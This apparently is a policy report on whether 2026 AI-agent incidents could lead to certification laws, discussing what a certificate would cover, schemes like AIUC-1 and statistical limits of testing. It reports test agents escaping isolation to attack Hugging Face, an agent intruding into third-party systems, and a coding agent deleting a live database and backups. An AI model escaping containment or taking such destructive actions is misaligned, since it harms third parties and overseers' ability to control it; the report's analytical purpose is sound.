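In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), that the tool was the only new element and belonged to Binance, not the attackers.

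The Binance theft caused far more financial damage than all the incidents above, but it makes a weak case for certifying agents. The public can already blame North Korea, and governments can respond with sanctions, police work and rules for exchanges. Certification could still have helped if it had tested whether outsiders could take over the tool. But its advocates would have to show that the theft would have failed without the tool.

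The deadliest event of the year in which AI may have played a part was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war on Iran, which began on 28 February. In that war, Palantir's Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude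 had played.

The Minab strike had many victims, including children, but any law that followed would more likely restrict how armed forces use AI than require certificates for office agents. The military holds the evidence about the cause, people chose the target, and civilian product rules usually exempt weapons.

### Six kinds of possible trigger

An AI agent could break into a third party's systems to complete a difficult task, as one did in 2026. The likely victims are companies, public agencies and the people whose records they hold. The developer can often establish the agent's role from its logs, but an outsider cannot, so METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could involve searching the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour,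 or retraining a model without part of the data to see what changes.

An agent can destroy data or services using access it has been given. For example, a hospital might let an agent tidy its appointment system, and the agent might delete the next month's bookings. The hospital and its patients would notice within hours, and the account's activity log would list the commands the agent had issued. Blame would be harder to assign. In the PocketOS case, the model, the coding tool and the hosting service came from three companies, and the customer had chosen to combine them.

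An agent that pays bills for thousands of small firms could cause financial loss by accepting forged bank details, as in the supplier example at the start of this report. The victims would be the firms, their suppliers and perhaps savers at a bank. Payment records would show where the money went. But when money is stolen, investigators and the press look for the thief first, as they did with Binance.

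An AI agent that copies medication lists between two record systems could injure or kill patients by entering a dose in the wrong unit. A single death could easily look like an ordinary medical error, because the patient was already ill, a doctor signed the order and a nurse gave the drug. If several patients died, investigators would need to compare many records to trace the deaths to the agent.

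An AI agent that adjusts settings for an electricity network could cause an infrastructure failure by sending a bad configuration to many substations at once. The failure would affect everyone in the region, and patients who depend on electrical equipment at home would be among the most vulnerable. Investigators would need time to establish the cause, because protective systems react to one another within seconds. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, in which AI agents had no known part, European investigators took until October to publish their factual account.

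One fault repeated across many customers can multiply any of these harms. A developer's update to the model behind thousands of agents might make them all misread the same kind of document. The victims would be spread across many firms and countries. The cause would be easier to show than for any other trigger, because every failure would begin soon after the update. CrowdStrike found the fault behind its 2024 outage within hours, for instance. The incidents at Irregular were a small example of a shared fault, in which one testing company's mistake affected several developers.

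### Which kinds resemble earlier accidents

The accidents that led to certification laws had victims whom the public could identify, usually many of them. Most had a clear cause, and all happened in a field that already had a regulator. The table applies these features to each kind of trigger. Its entries are judgements about a typical case.

| Kind of trigger | Identifiable victims | Clarity of cause | Existing regulator with approval powers |
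|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Rarely | Clear to the developer, slow for others | Rarely |
| Destroyed data or services | Sometimes | Usually clear, with blame shared | In some sectors |
| Financial loss | If savers lose money | Clear payments, competing culprits | In banking |
| Bodily harm | Yes | Unclear for a single case | In medicine |
| Infrastructure failure | Yes, if people die | Slow to establish | In most countries |
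| One fault, many customers | Depends on the harm | Clearest | Depends on the sector |

Intrusions were the most frequent kind of incident in 2026, but their features are the least likely to lead to certification. The strongest candidate is a single faulty update that injures patients in many hospitals within a few days. The victims would be identifiable, their injuries would have a common cause, and in the United States the FDA already approves some medical software. The drug Elixir Sulfanilamide similarly killed identifiable people in many places, and officials could trace every shipment.

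Such an accident might produce only a narrow law, just as the elixir deaths led Congress to add only the clause on new drugs to the 1938 Act. A hospital disaster could lead to certification of medical agents but not of agents that handle payments or run computer networks. A rule for all agents would be more likely after a fault that harmed people in several sectors at once, because no single regulator would be responsible for the problem. The lack of a single responsible regulator would also make the rule take longer to write.

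Australia does not fit this ranking well. The Medicare breach had no identifiable victims and did hardly any direct damage, yet the government promised a regulator within seven weeks of announcing the breach. It probably helped that the breach hit the government itself, through a scheme that nearly every Australian uses, and that ministers were already interested in AI safety legislation, for which the breach gave them more fuel, in Information Age's words. An incident that does little harm may therefore be enough to create a regulator where politicians already want one. It is less clear that such an incident could justify keeping agents off the market until they are certified, which costs businesses far more than a duty to report.

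### Why no certification law followed in 2026

One explanation is that it is too early. Early December is less than five months after the Hugging Face attack, and the fastest of the six earlier laws took eight months. The incidents have already led to bills, a government investigation and company pledges. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House committing them to four layers of controls and audits.

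The harm was also mild. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, and they think none of the breakouts clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in US state laws. Legislators who wanted to hold a hearing had no injured person to call as a witness. They could point only to a false tip in a spam folder and to companies that hadn't known they had been attacked. The public learned of most incidents from the developer, often in the same announcement that described the remedy.

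Even if the harm had been worse, certification would have been an odd remedy for most of these incidents. A certificate that a developer needs before selling an agent would not have applied to an unreleased research model on a test network. Aviation regulators control test flights as well as finished aircraft, and a law on agents could also certify test facilities or require approval for dangerous tests. But the obvious lessons from 2026 were that developers should isolate their tests better and tell victims sooner, and the responses have mostly concerned isolation, monitoring and reporting. PocketOS was the main exception, but the damage there was small and reversible.

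Responsibility was also hard to assign. US computer crime law requires proof that someone intended to enter a system without permission, and Fischer and Presta point out that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself. A person familiar with the tests told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so their expectations differed. After an air crash, investigators with legal powers would settle such questions. Here the companies largely investigated themselves or chose their investigators, although the outside investigators had considerable access. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 agent transcripts but limited the Hugging Face inquiry to one week of July. Anthropic's later agreement lets METR look beyond the periods in which the incidents occurred.

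Industry opposition explains less than it did in 1938. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would welcome safety requirements for the most advanced developers, and Amodei called for slower development. But companies that support requirements in general may still oppose a certificate that could delay a product. According to the International Bar Association, the Trump administration largely dismantled the previous government's AI safeguards in 2025 as barriers to innovation, so supporters of certification also had few federal rules to build on.

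### Forecasts of larger incidents

Several people who studied the 2026 incidents expect more, but few say when or how bad they will be. According to the Australian review, further incidents are likely because advanced systems will keep behaving in ways that are hard to predict and control, and because OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable cases elsewhere. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also expects more, because nobody can guarantee that future models will be unable to do similar things. OpenAI predicted in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, some will be run by people with far less monitoring than OpenAI, which took a week to notice the attack.

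In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a member of the METR and Redwood investigation went further and called the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last one. This is a personal opinion, but the investigator had studied the evidence closely.

Gartner, which advises companies on technology, forecast in 2024 that by 2028 a quarter of security breaches at companies would be traceable to the abuse of AI agents. In February 2026 it forecast that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Both forecasts are analysts' judgements, stated without a probability, from a firm that sells advice about such risks. The infrastructure forecast is more relevant to certification because a national shutdown would be sudden, visible and hard to dismiss, even if its cause took months to establish.

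Even if a forecast of an accident is correct, a certification law may not follow by the end of 2028. The six earlier laws took a median of about two years from accident to passage. At that pace, the accident would have to happen before the end of 2026 for a law to pass by the end of 2028. At the pace of the 1938 drug law, an accident as late as April 2028 could still lead to a law by then.

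## What a certificate for an agent would cover

A law requiring certification of AI agents would have to specify what the certificate covers. An examiner could certify the model, the complete agent (the model with its instructions, tools and permissions), a stated use of the agent, the organisation that builds it or the organisation that runs it. The choice determines which faults the examiner could find.

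### Five things an examiner could certify

A coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's live database and backups shows how much depends on this choice. If a certificate had covered only Claude, the model inside the agent, the examiner would have tested general tendencies, such as whether the model checks with someone before doing something irreversible. One such examination serves every product built on the model, which keeps costs down. But the examiner would not have known that a customer would give the model access to a live database. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies agents, raised this objection in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to its *Response to Consultation*, an assessment of the model alone cannot establish whether a bank properly controls the agent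 it has built around that model.

A certificate for the complete agent would have covered the model, the coding tool (Cursor) and everything the tool lets the model do. The examiner could have set up a practice database and checked whether the agent deleted it without asking. This test is more realistic, but it still runs in the examiner's set-up. The customer decides which passwords to give the agent and where to keep backups, and may add tools the examiner never saw.

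The examiner could also certify an agent for one stated use, such as writing code on a test copy of a company's data. The examiner would then know which tests matter, and the certificate would not have covered work near a live database. But customers could still use the agent for something else.

An examiner certifies the organisation that builds the agent by checking how it tests updates, who may approve a release and how it handles complaints. This would catch a developer that releases untested updates, and the certificate can stay valid while the products change. But the examiner can miss a bad product from a company with good paperwork. In the PIP implant scandal, the examiner had audited the manufacturer's quality system, but the company had hidden its industrial silicone from the auditors.

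Finally, the certificate could cover the organisation that runs the agent. An examiner visiting PocketOS could have asked whether the agent's account needed the power to delete live data, and whether there were any backups it could not delete. Examiners for the other kinds of certificate would largely take these arrangements on trust. But a business cannot easily find a fault in a model it has bought. An update could make agents misread doses in hundreds of hospitals even if every hospital followed its approved procedures.

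### How other fields choose

Regulators in the United States and Europe approve medical devices for an intended use, which the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. A company that sells a scalpel for cutting tissue and later advertises it for cutting the cornea may need a new approval, even if the blade is the same. Doctors are generally still allowed to use a device for other purposes, so this approach controls sellers' claims better than buyers' behavior.

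The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the vehicle separately from its operation. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation specifies where or in what circumstances it may do so. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. For journeys with nobody on board who is responsible for taking over, the Act provides for a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems such as breakdowns. One company may hold both roles.

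In nuclear power, the main legal permission goes to the operator. A British site licence names one company and one site, and the company cannot transfer it. One of the regulator's 36 standard licence conditions requires the company to control changes to its own organisation, because cutting maintenance staff can make an unchanged reactor more dangerous. Regulators also assess reactor designs, but approving a design does not entitle anyone to run a reactor.

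The British system for vehicles is probably the best model for agents. A developer can be responsible for how its agent behaves, and the company running the agent can be responsible for its access and supervision. The Act also requires an operator's licence only where no person in the vehicle is in charge, so a similar law for agents could exempt businesses whose employees check every step. Nuclear site licences work because there are few sites and inspectors can get to know each one. A regulator could license companies whose agents control electricity networks in the same way, but hardly every shop with a booking agent.

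### Tool combinations and operating envelopes

Suppose a developer sells one model with ten optional tools, including email, customer records and payments. If each customer can switch each tool on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If each tool can instead be off, limited to reading data, or allowed to read and change it, the number rises to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. An examiner who spent one day on each of the 1,024 combinations would need almost three years, and the developer would probably replace the model several times in that period.

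An examiner would need to test an agent's ten tools in combination as well as separately, because the tools affect one another. Reading email is fairly harmless, and so is paying suppliers from an approved list, but an agent that does both can fall for a forged invoice. Ten tools form 45 pairs, which an examiner could manage. But some harms need three tools, and there are 120 groups of three. To leak customer records to a stranger, for example, an agent might need one tool to read the stranger's message, another to open the records and a third to send the reply.

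The usual way to shrink the problem is to approve an agent only within an operating envelope, meaning the tasks, permissions, tools and conditions that the approval covers. AIUC also includes in the envelope the agent's users, data and counterparties, the actions that need approval, and the rules for passing a problem to a person. The table shows how restricting the tools alone would affect the number of combinations.

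| What the certificate allows | Combinations to consider |
|---|---|
| Any of ten tools, each read-only or able to change data | 59,049 |
| Any of ten tools | 1,024 |
| Any three or fewer of the ten | 176 |
| Any of four named tools | 16 |
| Four named tools, always switched on | 1 |

Even the last row leaves the examiner with plenty to do, because one combination of tools can meet endlessly varied documents and requests.

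How much an envelope helps depends on what enforces its limits. Having the payment system reject any refund above $100 is safer than instructing the model never to issue one, because the model might misread or ignore the instruction. Whether the agent follows its instructions is also one of the things the examiner is trying to find out. A contract that forbids the customer to add tools only lets the developer complain after the customer has added them. In the refund example in AIUC's submission, the company permits only approved tools, sets limits on transactions and records every tool call, and an outside tester then tries to make the agent do something unauthorised.

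Limits of this kind also change what the examiner has to prove. If the payment system rejects refunds above $100 and stops after 50 a day, the agent can lose at most $5,000 a day through refunds, however badly it behaves. The examiner can then concentrate on the payment system, which is ordinary software and far more predictable than the model. This works well for harms that a company can count in money or records, but badly for medicine, where a single wrong dose can kill.

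Technical limits can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's test agents got online and attacked Hugging Face. An examiner would therefore have to test those limits, preferably with an agent as capable as the one they are supposed to contain.

### Stating the use of a general-purpose agent

Certifying an agent for its intended use requires a clearly defined use. That is easy for an agent that books appointments at a dental practice, but a general-purpose agent might write a letter, sort job applications and compare insurance policies for the same customer. If the developer gives the intended use as "office work", no practical set of tests can represent it. An average score would not help much, since an agent could do well on letters and reports and still make serious mistakes in payroll.

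The developer could instead exclude uses such as medicine, hiring and credit decisions in its terms of service and seek a certificate for everything else. This protects the developer better than the public unless something stops customers from ignoring the exclusions. AIUC recommends that banks record intended, restricted and prohibited uses for each important deployment, which is more practical because a bank knows what it wants the agent for.

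The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. Its strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and for critical infrastructure, and the classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider (the Act's term for the developer or seller), so someone is legally responsible for the new use. But a small recruitment agency that starts sorting applications with a general agent would then be responsible for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

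A workable approach might be to certify a general-purpose agent once for behaviour that matters in every job, such as respecting permissions and stopping when told to. Each dangerous use would then need its own approval, with narrower operating limits. The general certificate would reduce the work needed for these approvals, although examiners would still have to test a medical agent on medical records.

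### Autonomy levels and autonomy certificates

An envelope can also set how much an agent may do without its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, so a developer could sell the same model with the same tools at any of five levels. The table applies these levels to a company that receives a supplier's invoice.

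| Level | User's role | How the company handles the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee does the work and asks the agent for help, such as a summary |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the steps, and the employee can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the employee for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but stops when it needs a password or permission for an important step |
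| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the employee can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, instructions and tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case". This resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An autonomy case argues only that the agent will not exceed a certain level of autonomy. A government institute, non-profit organisation or company would then run its own private tests and issue the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change was small.

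To find an agent's level, the examiner would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5. Otherwise the examiner would repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until the agent reached that rate. With a 90% threshold, for example, an agent would be level 3 if it processed 60% of invoices correctly alone, 80% when an employee could approve or reject its steps, and 93% when it could also ask for advice.

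This procedure fits the certificate badly because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate is supposed to guarantee what the agent will not do alone. A careless agent that pays every invoice without asking anyone would fail the first round, and the examiner might give it a low level or none at all. A certifier would also need to count how often an agent acts alone when it should have asked. Feng and colleagues present their evaluation method as an early idea.

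The autonomy level is also a poor measure of danger, as their own distinction between autonomy and agency shows. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision and harm nobody, while one with many powerful tools may ask for advice constantly and still be dangerous if the advice is bad. They also note that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval, and that bored users may approve whatever the agent proposes. An autonomy level is therefore more useful as one condition within an operating envelope than as a certificate on its own.

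Certifiers would first have to agree on a scale of autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy, and warns that rules that ignore differences between agents could burden simple ones or let dangerous ones through. The proposed scales also measure different things. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some are based on how the agent performs tasks, others on the role it plays towards the user, and that of Feng and colleagues on the role the user plays. AIUC's definition of autonomy includes the reversibility and possible consequences of an agent's actions, while Feng and colleagues' definition does not. An agent could therefore rate high on one scale and low on another for the same behaviour.

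### Agents that call other agents

Many agents pass work to other agents, as Fable 5.2 did in Anthropic's tests. A company's AI travel agent might also ask an airline's agent to change a booking. Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as a user, even if it is another AI agent. A level 4 agent could therefore get all its approvals from software. If a regulator wants human oversight, the certificate has to state that the approver is a person.

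Certifying each agent separately does not make the group safe. A purchasing agent might be allowed to spend up to $500 without approval, while a planning agent divides large jobs into small ones. If the planning agent splits a $5,000 order into ten $500 parts, the purchasing agent can place all ten without breaking its limit. The examiner would find this only by testing the two agents together, or by checking whether the limit applies to the whole order.

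One solution is to treat every outside agent as an untrusted tool. The certificate would then cover what information and authority the certified agent may hand over, and how it uses the outside agent's answer. This keeps the examination manageable, but the examiner still cannot learn from it what the outside agent will do with the authority it receives. Alternatively, the law could allow certified agents to delegate only to other certified agents. Feng and colleagues suggest storing the autonomy certificate with the agent's other data so that other agents can read it, which would make such a rule easier to enforce. The rule would also exclude most agents in the early years, when few would have certificates.

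Regulators are only starting to deal with linked systems. In 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. The guidelines address complex and interconnected systems, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

### What existing schemes certify

Companies can already buy several certificates that mention AI, but many are awarded without anyone examining an agent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation manages its AI. Companies that use or build AI can be certified. An auditor checks whether the system exists and whether the company follows it. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British certification company BSI, advertises that three national accreditation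 bodies have recognised BSI as competent to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. This accreditation is an advantage over newer schemes, but a company could hold the certificate and still sell an agent that no outsider has tested.

AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025, comes closest to a certificate for an agent. The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Six require outside tests at least every three months. The testers check whether attackers can manipulate the agent, whether it produces harmful, out-of-scope or invented answers, whether it uses its tools in unauthorised ways, and how it handles other risks specific to the customer. Most of the other requirements concern safeguards, policies, plans and records. For the most serious kinds of misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological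 weapons, the main evidence that AIUC recommends is the model developer's own test results.

The standard also distinguishes between measures a company should take and measures it may take. Those it should take include restricting an agent to approved tools and capping its transactions. The optional ones include requiring human approval for sensitive tool calls, preventing an agent from silently inheriting the permissions of the agent that called it, and recording what an agent delegates to others. Two certified agents could therefore differ greatly in how much they do without human involvement and in how easily an investigator could reconstruct what they did.

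Schellman, an auditing firm that sells these audits, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). The applicant first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and documents, helps close them and then tests the agents. An auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman says most companies need four to eight weeks. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, the certificate is valid for 12 months, and the company must have the technical tests repeated at least every three months to keep it.

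In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser sees scope as one of the scheme's weak points. He writes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition in July 2026, but a definition would not stop a seller from choosing its simplest agent for the audit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions, tools and data flows the auditor examined, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results. He also notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

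AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board against relying too much on certificates, because a provider's certificate does not show that a bank has configured and controlled a particular agent properly. This advice is sound, and it also favours AIUC's business, since it calls for more review of individual deployments. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance in the same document.

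The Cloud Security Alliance, a membership organisation that promotes cloud security, runs a public registry with several grades of AI assurance. At Level 1 of its STAR for AI scheme, a company fills in a questionnaire about its security measures that no outside auditor checks, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The company can add a badge by having software evaluate the questionnaire. The first version of Level 2 combined the questionnaire and the automated score with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. When it launched that level in November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to reach it. A second route to Level 2 now builds on ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security.

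STAR for AI mainly covers an organisation and the security of its AI services. The Cloud Security Alliance has announced that companies in the STAR registry that also hold an AIUC-1 certificate can display the AIUC-1 mark there. The registry may therefore list a company that answered a questionnaire about itself alongside one whose agent AIUC tests every quarter, and a customer would have to open each entry to see the difference.

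### Standards in Europe and the United States

In the EU, the most important documents will be harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission has requested them for ten areas under the AI Act, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities have to prove that the product breaks the rules, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have this effect. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

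The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the new standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard that "changes everything". It covers how the developer's organisation controls, documents and maintains its AI systems. A developer with a poor quality system would have to improve it, but the standard contains no test that an agent could fail.

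Standards that deal more directly with how a product behaves are taking longer. In 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed some AI standards to skip the usual final vote if the public consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) attributes this exceptional measure to urgent demand. Even so, the standard on risk management was still only a draft for consultation in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists a framework for trustworthy AI among the standards still in development.

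These delays have already affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Any country that wanted to certify agents soon after an accident would face the same problem, because examiners need agreed requirements to apply.

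The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, began work on standards for agents. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the aim is for people to be able to adopt agents with confidence and for agents to work securely for their users and alongside other systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the plan includes industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists consultations with deadlines in March and April, and tells clients that the resulting standards may later influence purchasing requirements and financial supervision.

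If NIST's work on identity lets agents prove which product and version they are, a bank's website could check an agent's certificate before letting it make a payment. Certifiers would still need separate requirements for how the agent should behave once it has access.

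## How an agent would be shown to be safe enough

Before testing an agent, an examiner needs a limit on how often it may fail and a way to show that it stays within that limit. Ordinary testing can show this when occasional failures are tolerable, but when one failure could kill many people, it would take far more tests than anyone could run. Software engineers described this problem decades before AI agents existed.

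### How other fields set their targets

The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a failure that would probably destroy an airliner should occur less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system only just meets this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They do not consider the target unreasonable, because an airliner has many critical systems.

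The target excludes software faults. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out from the records of similar pumps, but software faults are there from the start, and each causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. Aviation authorities therefore ask how carefully the manufacturer developed and checked the software, and do not require a measured failure rate. DO-178C, the guidance the FAA accepts for this purpose, sets out five levels based on the worst effect a software failure could have.

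| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort or injuries, and much more work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

At Level A, the developer must trace all the code to written requirements and show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The guidance leaves out methods for predicting software reliability because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to an explanation quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

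This approach does not work for an AI model. Nobody writes a requirement for each of its billions of weights, and the weights do not contain decisions a tester could examine one at a time. An examiner could apply DO-178C to the payment software an agent uses, but not to the model that decides whom to pay.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics in places such as chemical plants, sets limits on failure rates at four safety integrity levels. For equipment that runs continuously, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows less than one per 100 million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard strongly recommends statistical testing of software at level 4, but also that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

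Medicine has no single acceptable failure rate, because regulators weigh a product's benefits against its risks for a particular group of patients. They may approve a cancer drug that makes one patient in ten seriously ill if it prolongs lives, but would reject a sleeping pill with the same side effects. By this reasoning, an agent that makes a mistake in one medication order in 10,000 would be an improvement on staff who make one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons often make mistakes.

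Benefit and risk are harder to weigh when they fall on different people. A patient who takes a risky drug also gets its benefit, but when a company's agent sends a supplier's payment to a thief, the supplier is harmed by an agent that benefits the company. An error rate that is acceptable to the company may therefore be too high for everyone else.

A regulator also has to decide whether to count failures per action, per task or per hour, because the choice affects how reliable an agent appears. For example, if an agent makes a serious error in one command in 10,000 and a typical task takes 200 commands, about one task in 50 will contain a serious error.

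### The rule of three

Suppose an examiner gives an agent n independent tests and it passes them all. If its true probability of failing any one test is p, then its probability of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a clean run very unlikely. By convention, the examiner rules out any value that would have given the agent less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The highest value that remains satisfies

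(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, an examiner who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most 1% of the time. The 95% means that this method sets the limit too low in no more than 5% of cases. The agent may well fail much less often than 1% of the time, but the tests haven't shown it.

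An agent might perform 10 million actions a day for a payments company that tolerates one serious error a day. The highest acceptable error rate is then one in 10 million, so the examiner needs about 30 million tests without a serious error. The agent performs that many actions in three days, and copies of it could run the tests in parallel, but checking the results is much harder. If a person needs one minute to check each action, 30 million checks take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people.

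Software can make some of these checks, such as whether a payment matches its invoice. A plausible but wrong decision is harder to detect automatically. If the checkers miss half of all serious errors, the examiner needs 60 million clean tests instead of 30 million. A single observed failure raises the requirement from 30 million tests to about 47 million.

The table applies the same rule to several targets.

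| Highest tolerated failure rate | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One wrong refund in 1,000 | 3,000 refunds |
| One serious error a day in 10 million daily actions | 30 million actions |
| One serious error a year in 10 million daily actions | 11 billion actions |
| One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

An examiner could easily run 3,000 refunds, so statistical testing is a realistic way to certify an agent for work where one error in 1,000 is acceptable.

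### What researchers found about planes and cars

Butler and Finelli did this kind of calculation for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a flight computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. A tester would therefore expect to wait 1.14 million years for one computer to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 running at once.

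Developers normally repair each fault they find, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether they could extrapolate the resulting improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

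Butler and Finelli found a more hopeful case, in which a system receives only one input a month. If each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough. Some agents act this rarely. One that reorders a factory's raw materials once a month makes only 12 decisions a year, so an examiner could simulate thousands of years of its work. But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

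Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Showing that it has a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. A shorter test would be enough only if the tester already had strong scientific reasons to trust the program.

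They doubt that a developer's good record provides such reasons. If a company's first five products were all safe enough, and nothing else is known about its methods, the probability that the sixth will be safe enough is 6/7, or about 86%. Even that figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones. This limits what an examiner can conclude about an agent from certifying the organisation that builds it.

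Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock applied the problem to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Some deaths would probably occur along the way, and measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

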